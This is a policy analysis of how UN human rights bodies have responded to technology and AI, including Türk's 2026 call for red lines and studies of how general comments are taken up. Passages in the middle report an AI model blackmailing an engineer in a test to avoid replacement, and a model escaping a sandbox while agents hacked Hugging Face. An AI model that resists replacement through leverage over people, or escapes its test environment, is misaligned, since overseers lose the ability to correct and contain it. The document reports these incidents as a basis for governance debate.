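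The dispute continued after the judgment, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data among public bodies and private partners to fight crime and fraud. A Dutch district court's ruling isn't binding in other countries, although campaigners there could cite it.

### Which reports people remember

These three reports are famous because something happened afterwards. Every mandate normally produces at least one report a year, so the special procedures published several hundred between 2013 and 2019. Some must have warned about technologies that governments then did nothing about, and others about dangers that never arrived, but nobody describes those reports as early. Alston's 2010 proposal is easier to trace than most failures because his successor revived and cited it.

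A fairer test would be to take every report on technology from a given year and record, over the next decade, whether any government, court or company used it and whether they would have acted without it. The researcher would still have to make some judgments. In the spyware case, someone who attributed every measure adopted after May 2019 to Kaye's report would judge it a great success.

In all three cases, the users of the technology were governments, which bought the weapons and the spyware and ran the welfare system. The rapporteurs could therefore appeal to duties that states already had. The cases don't show whether a rapporteur could change what a private developer builds for the general public, which limits what can be learned from them about frontier AI.

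### Letters to governments

Letters are a less selective measure than famous reports, because the UN counts them all. Each letter puts an allegation to the government concerned and asks for an explanation, and several mandate holders often sign it. The UN normally keeps the letter confidential for 60 days, then publishes it with any reply. In recent years the special procedures have sent roughly 500 to 1,000 letters a year, and governments have answered very roughly half.

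Reply rates are a weak measure of results because they count a two-paragraph denial of everything but miss a government that quietly releases a prisoner without writing back. Letters also go disproportionately to countries where victims have lawyers or campaigners who can contact Geneva, so the number a state receives is a poor measure of how badly it behaves.

On 3 November 2002 a missile, allegedly fired from a US drone, killed six men in a car in Yemen. Asma Jahangir, then the special rapporteur on executions, wrote to the US government that month to ask how the strike was consistent with international law. The correspondence continued under her successor, Alston, without producing an answer.

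By 2010 Alston had concluded that the United States was effectively refusing to engage directly with the Council or its rapporteur. Officials defended the programme anonymously in the press and gave no concrete information about who could be killed, what safeguards protected civilians or who was accountable. Alston thought a government could publish its legal criteria and say whether it had investigated a mistaken killing without revealing intelligence sources. In the two months after he submitted a critical report to the Council, the press and researchers reported ten more strikes near the Pakistan-Afghanistan border.

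A rapporteur could write to an AI developer to ask how it tests its models, but the company would have no legal duty to answer, and the rapporteur would have no way to check any answer it gave.

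## Document survey: what UN human rights bodies have said about AI, and when

UN human rights experts noticed AI early. Kaye published a report on AI and freedom of expression in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that put rights at serious risk, until governments had safeguards in place. Since 2024 the UN bodies have published on AI several times a year, almost always on how governments and companies use it. The possibility of developers losing control of their models became prominent only in September 2026, when Türk, Bachelet's successor, raised it in a speech and a letter.

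### An inventory in 2024

By 2023 there was enough of this material that the Human Rights Council, in resolution 53/29, asked OHCHR to catalogue it. OHCHR mapped the work and recommendations of the Council, the treaty bodies, the special procedures and OHCHR itself on digital technologies, including AI. It also identified gaps, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), a guide for students who simulate the Council. Scott Campbell, a senior OHCHR official, presented the mapping report to the Council at the start of July 2024, as recorded in the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024).

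The report took about a year. The Council requested it four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the official version is dated 20 August 2024. About three weeks later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Most frontier developers have since adopted that approach.

A catalogue of recommendations doesn't become outdated when a new model comes out, so its timing matters less than that of a text about particular systems. Its main use is to show what is missing. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, when OHCHR built on this work in 2026, it stressed that states' own obligations concerning AI had received comparatively little attention. The gap is surprising because these institutions' main job is to tell states what their obligations are. Many of the earlier texts dealt with one right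 or one kind of use, and others with the responsibilities of companies, so probably nobody had felt responsible for the general question. OHCHR took almost two more years to publish an answer.

The Council also requested a study from its Advisory Committee in resolution 57/5, at its session of September and October 2024. The Committee was still collecting inputs in May 2026, about 19 months later. At ten working days a year, its members had at most about 16 days in session over that period. Contributions sent that May would have described very different AI systems from those the Council knew about when it requested the study.

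### Buyers in one report, developers in another

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains how the Guiding Principles apply to governments and companies that acquire and use AI systems but don't develop them. It focuses mainly on governments.

Its members focused on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a specific task, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. By May 2025 the most advanced systems were no longer narrow. ChatGPT had been available for two and a half years, and developers were selling general-purpose models that could browse the web and write software. But the report was about bodies such as welfare offices and police forces, which had probably bought mostly narrow systems.

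The Working Group found that many governments and companies knew little about the AI systems they were using. Officials who buy AI have little time to question vendors' claims and often lack the expertise to do so. Only a few large companies develop AI, so buyers also have limited choice and can become locked in to one supplier.

The Working Group reported some practical remedies. Chile has issued standard contract language asking suppliers for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. A bill in the Philippines would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable. The Working Group thought human oversight would not always be enough, because some decisions should not be automated at all.

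It also looked for gaps in the newest binding laws. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems but allows companies to export them outside the EU. The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, but largely lets each government decide how far to apply it to other companies. Both laws have broad exceptions, such as the treaty's exception for national security.

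The Working Group's strongest recommendation was that governments urgently agree on a list of prohibited uses, including real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. It also wanted companies and public authorities to carry the burden of proof when someone alleges harm from AI, which would help people such as rejected loan applicants who can't see how an algorithm ranked them.

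When the Working Group presented the report, its Chair said it covered the procurement and deployment of AI but not its development, according to the Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). The Chair added that the issues were closely connected and that human rights belonged in every stage of an AI system's life. At the same Council session, OHCHR presented a separate report on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, including those that design and develop AI, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*.

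Dividing the work this way makes sense for writing two reports on a schedule, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. If a ministry buys a chatbot that gives wrong advice about benefits, the fault may lie in the model's training, the vendor's adaptation or the ministry's setup. The Working Group recommended that buyers demand documentation of a system's capabilities, limitations and data. Such documentation would help only if the developer had tested for the problem and was willing to share the results.

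The Working Group's report is dated 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported that, in a test, the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. A list of prohibited uses would not cover this behaviour, because it appeared in testing, before any customer had used the model. Türk mentioned this kind of blackmail at the Council about 16 months later.

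### General Comment 27 leaves AI out

All of these reports came from OHCHR, special procedures or the Council's own experts. The treaty bodies, whose interpretations carry more weight in court, contributed much less. The Working Group's examples of the UN work it drew on include three UN agencies and eleven reports by special procedures, but no treaty body. It had less reason to cite treaty bodies because it was interpreting the Guiding Principles, which are not a treaty, but it would probably have included one with a well-known text on AI.

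Javier Surasky criticised the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights for leaving AI out of General Comment 27, its September 2025 text on sustainable development. The criticism is correct, but the omission looks less odd because the comment concerns the environmental side of sustainable development, where readers would not expect a discussion of algorithmic welfare decisions or automated hiring.

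But AI also affects the environment. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and often water, and the Committee's treaty protects the right to water. Four months before the adoption, the Working Group had listed the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment among the rights that AI puts under pressure. The Committee could easily have added a sentence asking governments to assess the environmental effects of large computing facilities, without needing to understand how a language model works.

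In the Committee's defence, it had already discussed AI, alongside robotics and biotechnology, in its 2020 general comment on science. There it told states to impose a legal duty of human rights due diligence on non-state actors, especially large technology companies. A lawyer could use that passage against a government that leaves frontier developers unregulated. The Committee wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT's release and has not needed to withdraw it.

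None of the ten treaty bodies appears to be working on a general comment devoted to AI. The Human Rights Committee finished General Comment No. 38 in November 2026 and could choose a new topic soon. If it chose privacy or AI in March 2027 and took 16 to 23 months, the text would appear between July 2028 and February 2029. The closest existing text is General Comment No. 25 of the Committee on the Rights of the Child, on the digital environment.

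UN bodies issued a joint statement on AI and children's rights in 2026. De Frouville had suggested roughly this form for privacy in 2018. A joint statement is quicker to produce than a general comment but probably carries less weight in court.

### Two reports in June 2026

The Council received two reports on AI at its session of June and July 2026. One, by Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, covered governing the digital sphere in the age of AI. The summary by the Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ) describes a profound change in how people get information and lists bias, manipulation and censorship among the risks. The legal questions are familiar to UN experts because they resemble those that La Rue answered about the internet in 2011.

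The same mandate has also issued joint declarations with its regional counterparts since 1999. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* carries the names of the UN rapporteur and the equivalent officials for the OSCE, the Americas and Africa. These declarations need the agreement of four people, which is much easier to get than that of a committee of 18, and they reach regional human rights systems that have their own courts or commissions.

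OHCHR's report, published on 18 June, is the broadest of these texts. It applies human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm, to states at every stage from the design of an AI system to its operation. OHCHR wanted the process to pick up harms that build up gradually or fall on a whole group, which an assessment of one decision at a time would miss. For example, a system might make a small error for every applicant from one district without giving any single applicant a strong complaint.

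For governments' own use of AI, OHCHR recommended public registries of AI systems, published impact assessments, and rights to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a person review them, according to the CADE Project. It also asked governments to remove legal barriers such as excessive trade-secret claims. Removing them would have helped in the SyRI case, where the judges could not examine the risk model. If a system's risks cannot be adequately reduced in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and military operations, OHCHR recommended that governments either ban the system or refrain from using it.

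The OHCHR report also said that states must regulate private actors across the whole supply chain, from developers and data brokers to infrastructure providers. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, it asked states to adapt due diligence to the cumulative effects of multiple AI agents. This brought it closer to the latest AI developments than the Working Group had been a year earlier.

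The reach of the recommendations was tested the next month, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and that fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved.

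OHCHR's advice to refrain from risky deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model escaped from a test. Its advice on audits and impact assessments might have, if a regulator had examined the sandbox before the test and known what to look for. The report gave governments a legal reason to supervise testing but not the technical content of a rule. It was still current a month after publication, but applying it to the incident would have taken a lot of additional work.

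### September 2026: a speech and a letter

Türk's emphasis changed during 2026. In February, he warned at an AI summit in India that AI without urgent guardrails could deepen inequality and amplify bias (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*). On 7 September, he told the Council that advanced AI could be an existential risk to humanity.

The most detailed account of the speech is by Raja (2026), in *UN*. Türk shared the concerns of people inside the industry and wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security before it was too late. He said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, and that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over it. He asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to at least agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification and for companies to work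 together much more closely on security.

Türk's speech still covered older subjects, including AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Several governments also had AI initiatives before the Council at that session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic employee, who stayed, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for continuing AI development while taking the time needed for adequate safeguards, with outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments.

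Türk's open letter followed on 14 September. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation by frontier companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He asked the countries that host these companies to do three things:

- require companies to report serious incidents
- verify what AI models are capable of
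- make human rights due diligence mandatory.

He wrote that the few states hosting the leading developers had a particular obligation to hold them to account. He said American and Chinese companies were at the forefront and wanted both countries to align their approaches so that competition would not become a race to the bottom. According to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), he sent the letter to both countries and AI developers, and said states and companies should also work through multilateral forums on a plan for governing frontier models, grounded in human rights law.

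Türk announced in his speech on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, that he would write to AI companies in the coming days, although the dates make the letter look like a response to the resignation. The resignation and the essay brought the letter far more attention than it would otherwise have had, and Türk had time to add a passage welcoming Amodei's proposal, which was two days old.

The drafting lag was therefore about a week from the announcement, compared with a median of 23 months for the general comments examined earlier. The agenda lag was about two months if measured from the Hugging Face incident in July, or about 16 months if measured from Anthropic's published blackmail test. Both are far below the six-year median for general comments. Evidently, a UN official who writes alone can come close to keeping pace with frontier AI.

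### Who replied, and what the letter is worth

Neither the companies nor the governments seem to have answered Türk publicly. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly supported Amodei's proposal, but they were endorsing a competitor's essay, not the High Commissioner's letter. This matters because Türk had welcomed the essay and industry self-regulation but insisted that governments had to regulate too.

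On 23 September the heads of leading AI companies urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that AI could outpace institutions. The companies' appeal overlaps with Türk's request nine days earlier but does not amount to a reply. They chose a body that can adopt binding decisions and where the United States and China both have a veto.

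The letter is not an interpretation of any treaty either. Türk runs the office that supports the treaty bodies but is not a member of any of them. Nobody voted on the letter or commented on a draft, and no committee will ask a government at its next review how it responded. If a campaigner took a government to court for failing to regulate a frontier developer, the lawyers would rely mainly on the Covenant and General Comment 36, which includes a duty to act on reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The letter could still serve as evidence that the government had been warned, and when.

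Türk had also published an open letter in November 2023, to the EU about its AI Act (reproduced in Civic Space Watch's *United Nations*, 2023). Negotiators already had a draft law and were about a month from political agreement, whereas in 2026 he was asking governments to begin work. The earlier letter therefore had a much better chance of changing specific wording, although the later one concerned a larger danger.

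Türk's speech also used "red lines" differently from the Working Group. The Working Group wanted to prohibit uses of AI such as social scoring, and a journalist or court can often establish whether a city practises it. Türk was describing behaviour and capabilities, which people can establish only by testing the model.

Türk did not make clear what would count as too powerful. Anthropic observed blackmail in an artificial scenario that its researchers had designed to put the model under pressure. Taken literally, Türk's sentence would classify any model that fails such a test as too powerful, including one that Anthropic released in May 2025 and many people then used for ordinary work. A regulator would need to decide how often the behaviour must occur, under what conditions, and whether the developer may retrain the model and try again. Türk's call for independent verification makes sense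 for this reason, but he did not propose a test.

### Subjects and addressees

The table sorts the main texts by subject and by whether they concern the people who develop AI or the people who use it.

| Text | Date | Main subjects | Developers or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR's mapping report | July 2024 | earlier UN work on digital technology | both |
| Working Group on buying and deploying AI | May 2025 | surveillance, bias, public services, remedies | users |
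| OHCHR on technology companies | June 2025 | companies' responsibility for human rights | both |
| Khan on expression | June 2026 | manipulation, censorship, bias | the online information system as a whole |
| OHCHR on due diligence | June 2026 | bias, surveillance, welfare, military use | both, with most detail on use by states |
| Türk's letter | September 2026 | loss of control, concentrated power | developers, through the states that host them |

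Most of the texts mention bias, and nearly as many mention surveillance. Digital welfare systems have been a steady concern since Alston's 2019 report. All three have identifiable victims, who can talk to a rapporteur, join a lawsuit or contribute to a submission. Loss of control of AI has produced few victims so far, so UN bodies heard little about it through these channels. It reached their agenda through developers' disclosures and newspaper stories.

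Concentrated power appeared in these texts before loss of control did, but its meaning has changed. In 2025 the Working Group treated it as a procurement problem, in which a ministry has few suppliers to choose from and cannot easily leave them. By September 2026 Türk was treating it as a political problem about who decides which risks everyone else must accept. He returned to it on 19 November, describing AI as run in a "medieval" way, according to Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026).

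The texts about users are the most detailed and the easiest to apply. A ministry could turn the 2025 and 2026 recommendations on procurement into a checklist within weeks. The material on developers is more general. Türk was most ambitious on frontier models, but he wrote only a few sentences on each measure. Part of the reason is that UN human rights experts know a lot about what ministries and police forces do but much less about how to test a model.

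### What the authors could see

The Working Group based its report on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, civil society organisations and academics, and on interviews and consultations. This method works well for learning how an employment office uses a scoring tool or how a supplier's contract hides the details, but poorly for learning what an unreleased model can do, because few of the people who know would write to a UN working group about it.

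Türk also relied on public information. When journalists asked about the dangers behind his speech, a spokesperson for his office pointed to the Hugging Face incident and suggested that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. OpenAI had confirmed its part in that incident in July, and more than one developer had published evaluations showing blackmail by AI models. Both of Türk's examples of overly powerful AI therefore match information that AI companies had chosen, or been pressed, to disclose.

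Relying on disclosures gives developers a reason to withhold worrying test results, because publishing them gives critics more to quote while withholding them avoids mention. The mandatory incident reports Türk proposed would reduce the advantage of withholding. They are probably the most useful of his three requests for the UN bodies themselves, because a report of a real incident needs less technical interpretation than a capability test.

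However, the reports would go to national regulators. If the United States required them, a UN committee would not learn what they contained unless the US government published them or included them in its own report to the committee.

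## Studies of uptake: who used the texts after adoption

The UN's main texts on AI date from 2025 and 2026, so there has been little time to use them. General Comment 25, on children's rights in the digital environment, was adopted nearly six years ago and is the best-documented UN human rights text on a digital subject. Regulators and legislators have used it, often after a campaign group brought it to them. Courts have hardly used it, though they have relied on older general comments about other subjects.

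### Seventy-nine state reviews

The Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted General comment No. 25 on 4 February 2021 and launched it on 24 March (Livingstone, 2021, *Children's rights in the digital environment*). From then on, the Committee could raise it with every government it reviewed. In *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process*, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined all 79 reviews up to July 2025, tracing the text and its themes through the Committee's questions, the reports from governments and campaigners, and the concluding observations.

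At first the Committee raised digital matters unevenly and mostly asked about sexual exploitation. It raised them more often over time, and by 2025 every review either cited the general comment or dealt with children's rights online in some depth. The recommendations also became more concrete, covering legislation, enforcement and safeguards on AI as well as awareness campaigns. Uptake was stronger on online protection and data governance than on children's participation, unequal access, impact assessments, corporate accountability and remedies, several of which would be the most expensive areas for companies.

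The 2025 figure is weaker evidence of uptake than it seems, because it includes reviews that discussed children online without citing the text. The Committee would probably have asked more about the internet anyway after the pandemic moved schooling online. A comparison with reviews from before 2021 would help to separate the pandemic's effect from that of the general comment. The Committee would also be expected, at a minimum, to apply its own general comment.

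The reviews show how campaigners can use a text. When the Committee reviewed Egypt, the organisation Maat for Peace told it about a data breach affecting 72,000 children. The Committee took up the example and cited the general comment when it recommended reparations and stronger privacy laws.

### How long it took to reach national law

*Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25* (Sylwander, 2026) looked for uses of the general comment outside the review process, through searches of legal and policy databases, 22 written submissions, regional consultations and interviews. It attributed influence based on explicit citations and on accounts from people who said they had used the text in negotiations. The table lists its main cases, with the lag counted from February 2021.

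| Instrument | Date | Months after adoption | Cites General Comment 25? | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2089, an engineering standard for age-appropriate services | late 2021 | about 9 | yes | 5Rights Foundation, IEEE |
| Irish guidance on processing children's data | December 2021 | 10 | yes | Data Protection Commission |
| General Assembly resolution 78/187 | December 2023 | 34 | yes | child rights groups |
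| African Union child online safety policy | 2024 | about 36 | yes | African Union Commission, 5Rights |
| Brazil's Resolution 245 | April 2024 | 38 | yes | Alana Institute |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 40 | yes, in its preamble | child rights groups |
| Ireland's Online Safety Code | October 2024 | 44 | similar provisions | media regulator, Ombudsman for Children, campaigners |
| Indonesia's Regulation 17/2025 | March 2025 | 49 | no | 5Rights, IEEE, UK data regulator |
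| Brazil's digital statute | September 2025 | 55 | listed as citing it | Alana Institute |

Guidance and technical standards appeared within a year of the general comment's adoption. The five binding national or EU instruments took between 38 and 55 months. The median was 44 months, nearly twice as long as the Committee spent drafting. The earliest of the five came about nine and a half years after the Committee's September 2014 discussion day on digital media, which led to the general comment.

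The shortest lags are partly a coincidence of timing. The Irish data regulator had published a draft of its guidance in December 2020, before the Committee finished the general comment, so it mainly had to add the comment to a nearly complete document. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, built its standard on principles from 5Rights, a British campaign group that had also helped with the general comment.

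Brazil went furthest. In Resolution 245, its national council for children's rights wrote that General Comment 25 "binds the interpretation" of the Convention online, which is more than the UN claims for its own general comments. The resolution bans commercial profiling of children and advertising targeted at them. Brazil's 2025 statute bans loot boxes (paid random rewards in games) for minors, requires reliable age checks and lets the data protection authority punish companies. Sylwander lists the statute as citing the general comment, although the provisions the study describes parallel the comment rather than cite it.

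The Alana Institute, a Brazilian children's organisation, built its proposals around the general comment and worked with the judiciary to promote them. The bill had been in Congress since 2022 but passed only in the weeks after a Brazilian influencer's video on the sexualisation of children online, which drew tens of millions of views in August 2025. A scandal had also prompted governments to act on spyware, but in Brazil campaigners already had a detailed bill before Congress.

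Indonesian officials consulted 5Rights, the IEEE and Britain's data regulator. Advocates told Sylwander that their advice came directly from the general comment, but the regulation doesn't mention the comment. Officials also drew on British, Irish and Californian codes and on EU data protection law. The ministry's detailed rules received 362 submissions in January 2026. Experts liked the focus on product design but worried that relying on parental consent would fail vulnerable children.

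5Rights was the main technical partner for an African Union policy that includes plans to train telecoms regulators on the general comment and on overseeing AI. African experts told Sylwander that few policymakers or campaigners on the continent knew the text. They also described technology companies lobbying child protection out of national laws, sometimes with promises of investment.

The EU AI Act is the most relevant case because it regulates AI directly. Two of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles, cite General Comment 25. One refers to children's specific rights, which the Committee had further developed for the digital environment. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Legislators found the comment usable three years after the Committee finished it, even though it predated ChatGPT's release by 21 months. One expert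 whom Sylwander interviewed attributed this to its technology-neutral wording.

### Governments that object in New York

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/187 by consensus, "taking note" of General Comment 25. In UN usage "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so Sylwander is generous in calling this a strong political endorsement. Iran said at the time that general comments were not binding and did not represent the position of member states. Nigeria dissociated itself from the reference because it thought the text neglected parents' rights, and Iraq had reservations about children consenting to the sharing of their data.

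Nigeria's National Digital Learning Policy, also from 2023, cites General Comment 25 to argue for connecting poor and rural pupils. The contrast with the government's speech in New York probably reflects two ministries with different concerns. It also suggests that such speeches don't reliably predict whether a government's officials will use a text at home.

The Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation that governments agreed in September 2024, refers to children's rights but does not mention the general comment, which campaigners had cited throughout the consultations. Some governments replied that a committee's interpretation didn't belong in a text that states had negotiated, and business representatives objected to the cost of impact assessments.

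### The funder was also an author

5Rights funded Sylwander's research and, according to its *Five years of General comment No. 25*, chaired the steering committee that developed the text. Livingstone, co-author of the 2025 study, was the Committee's lead drafter, according to the introduction to an article by Souter. In March 2026, 5Rights published an anniversary letter urging governments to implement the general comment, and the Committee's chair and vice-chair signed it.

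Much of this overlap has an innocent explanation. General comments have no budget, according to the journal InterMedia, so UNICEF or civil society has to pay for the work. As a result, the people who know a text best are those who wrote it and paid for it. They also have reasons to overestimate its influence, and Sylwander's study includes a flattering case study of 5Rights. But the study reports many findings a funder would not welcome, including low awareness, weak enforcement and an almost complete absence from the courts.

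Common origins are a more serious problem for measuring influence. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets data protection standards for online services that children use, came into force in September 2020, five months before the Committee adopted General Comment 25. 5Rights had also pushed for that code. Ireland developed its guidance alongside the British code, and Indonesia and Canada later drew on it. When an Indonesian rule resembles the general comment, both may derive from the British code. Sylwander acknowledges this difficulty and asks how the general comment contributed to change, without trying to isolate its effect.

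One way round this is to look at subjects that the general comment covers and the British code largely doesn't, such as children's participation in making policy and their freedom of expression. Both studies found that participation had spread less than protection, and Sylwander says the same of expression. This is only mild evidence that the British code and EU data protection law accounted for much of the influence, because governments might prefer protective rules wherever they came from.

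The success stories are also a selected group. *Left out and misunderstood* (Helsper, Rao and Lyons Longworth, 2025), a review of digital policies around the world for the same research centre, found that policies mentioning children rarely considered their rights beyond education and online safety.

A government can cite General Comment 25 and still do something that many of the text's supporters dislike. In 2024 Australia passed a law to keep children under 16 off social media. Australia's online safety regulator has promised to apply the law in line with the general comment, for example by limiting the data that age checks collect. Other experts in Sylwander's consultations warned that broad age restrictions can shut children out of services they have a right to use.

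### What national courts do with general comments

Sylwander searched national case law and the databases of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's top court, and found little evidence that judges had cited General Comment 25. Lawsuits take years, so more citations may come, but so few in the first five years is a poor start.

Judges do use general comments in other fields. In a 2018 article, *UN Human Rights Treaty Monitoring Bodies Before Domestic Courts*, Machiko Kanetake examined how domestic courts treat the treaty bodies' work. Some judges relied on a committee's interpretation, others mentioned it alongside other material, and some rejected it, but courts generally did not consider themselves bound. The International Law Association had reached a similar conclusion in 2004, adding that many courts gave the committees' findings considerable weight.

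Collections of cases like these probably exaggerate the committees' influence, because database searches find judges who cite a general comment but miss those who have never heard of it.

Some of the rejections have been blunt. In 2006 Britain's highest court considered whether torture victims could sue Saudi officials in English courts. The claimants relied on a remark by the Committee against Torture, in its review of Canada, that victims should be able to claim compensation for torture abroad. Lord Hoffmann wrote that he saw no value in the remark as an interpretation of the treaty. The Committee had given no reasons for it in its concluding observations, which have less room for reasoning than a general comment.

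### "Great weight" until the Court disagrees

In the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled, the International Court of Justice promised to give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations. The Court had to decide what the Covenant requires when a state expels a foreigner. It first worked out its own reading, then observed that the Committee's case law and its 1986 general comment on foreigners fully corroborated it. Because the two already agreed, the Court did not have to change its reading to defer to the Committee.

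*Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021) was a harder test. In 2017 the Emirates had ordered Qataris to leave the country. Qatar argued that the order violated the UN convention on racial discrimination, which forbids distinctions based on "national origin". The committee that monitors the convention had said in a 2004 general recommendation that treating people differently because of their citizenship can amount to discrimination. In 2019 it had also accepted jurisdiction over a complaint that Qatar filed with it.

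The Court recalled *Diallo* and said that it had carefully considered the committee's position, but it disagreed. By 11 votes to 6 it held that "national origin" does not include current nationality, which ended the case. It relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and on the drafting history, which showed that states had wanted to remain free to distinguish between citizens and foreigners.

Giving "great weight" to a committee's interpretation can still decide a close question or save a court the work of surveying the case law, but the interpretation gives way when the judges think the treaty's text and history support a different reading. On that basis, courts would be fairly unlikely to reject a general comment that applied the right to privacy to a police force's face-recognition system. They would be much more likely to reject one that announced a right to a human decision-maker,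 which Shany thinks would largely be new.

### From General Comment 36 to the Torres Strait

The Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 36, on the right to life, on 30 October 2018. Paragraph 62 lists environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development among the most pressing threats to the right to life of present and future generations. Earlier paragraphs say that states must address conditions that threaten life and that people are entitled to a life with dignity.

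The Human Rights Committee first applied General Comment 36 to environmental harm in July 2019, nine months after adopting it. Rubén Portillo, a farmer in Paraguay, had died in 2011 after neighbouring farms sprayed their fields with pesticides. The Committee found that Paraguay had violated his right to life by failing to enforce its own pesticide rules. In October 2019 it applied the text to climate change in the case of Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand had deported to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state. The Committee found no violation, but accepted that the effects of climate change could in principle make a deportation unlawful.

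The Torres Strait Islanders filed their complaint in May 2019, less than seven months after the Committee adopted the general comment. Eight islanders complained for themselves and six of their children, represented by lawyers from ClientEarth, an environmental charity. They said Australia had done too little to cut emissions and build sea walls. Salt water had damaged their gardens, and erosion threatened family graves.

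Australia argued that the right to life did not oblige it to prevent foreseeable deaths from climate change. The Committee relied on General Comment 36 to reject that argument, but in July 2022 it found no violation of the right, with four members dissenting. It did find that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to culture by adapting the islands too slowly to rising seas.

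The decision came 45 months after the general comment. The complaint took 38 months, less than the roughly five years that is now typical.

The islanders could probably have won without General Comment 36, since they won on articles that it doesn't interpret. The comment had some indirect effect, because the Committee's reasoning on home and family life built on the Paraguayan case, in which the Committee had used it. It also gave lawyers good reason to expect a hearing on climate change. But everyone who used the comment in this chain was either the Committee or somebody arguing before it, so the case is an example of a committee developing its own law and provides little evidence about whether others accept that law.

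The Committee found violations where the damage had already begun, but declined to find one where the worst damage was 10 to 15 years away. A complaint about loss of control of AI would rest almost entirely on future harm, so it would probably fail too.

### Water: eight years to a vote

The right to water was taken up more slowly but more widely. After the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted General Comment 15 in November 2002, governments including the United States and Canada disputed that the right existed. Supporters then took the issue to the Human Rights Council, which appointed an independent expert on water and sanitation in 2008. Bolivia put a resolution to the General Assembly, which recognised the right on 28 July 2010 by 122 votes to none, with 41 abstentions, including those of the United States and Canada.

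The resolution listed General Comment 15 among its sources but also covered sanitation, which the general comment had left out. Two months later the Human Rights Council affirmed, without a vote, that the right follows from the right to an adequate standard of living, which was more or less the Committee's argument. Canada accepted the right in 2012.

Courts began using General Comment 15 before the political debate over it was settled. In 2008 a South African judge drew on it in ordering Johannesburg to give residents of a Soweto township 50 litres of free water each per day, twice what the city provided. The Constitutional Court overturned the order in 2009 because it thought the government should set the amount. In 2011 Botswana's Court of Appeal ruled that a group of San people could reopen a borehole in the Kalahari. It cited both the general comment and the General Assembly's resolution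 on the right to water, although Botswana had not joined the Covenant that the comment interprets.

General Comment 15, on water, had almost no public consultation, while General Comment 25 had one of the widest of any UN human rights text. General Comment 15 has had much more success in court, but it has also had 18 more years to be used there, and water cases are easier to litigate than cases about data. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that long consultation is what persuades judges.

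### What helped, and which AI texts have it

General Comment 25 set out duties specific enough for legislators to copy. 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary* (2026), the letter that the Committee's chair signed, made ten demands and cited paragraphs of the general comment for nine of them. In Ireland, several organisations cited paragraph 38 when they asked the media regulator to require impact assessments.

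Experts from several regions told Sylwander that progress also came most easily where a data protection or online safety regulator already existed and could read the text into its mandate. The regulator's mandate matters too, as in Britain, where the data regulator treats the general comment as part of its job, while the communications regulator, Ofcom, has cited the text but does not regard itself as explicitly mandated to apply a child rights framework.

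Uptake probably depended most on the people who advocated for the text. In Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union, a specialised organisation spent years turning paragraphs into draft rules. Sylwander counts this dependence as a weakness, because uptake drops where no such group exists. Climate litigants played the same role for General Comment 36, although its sentence on climate change was vague. This suggests that determined advocates can make up for vague wording, at least before the committee that wrote it.

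The table applies these features to the texts that bear on AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| Text | Specific duties | Agency able to use it | Organised advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
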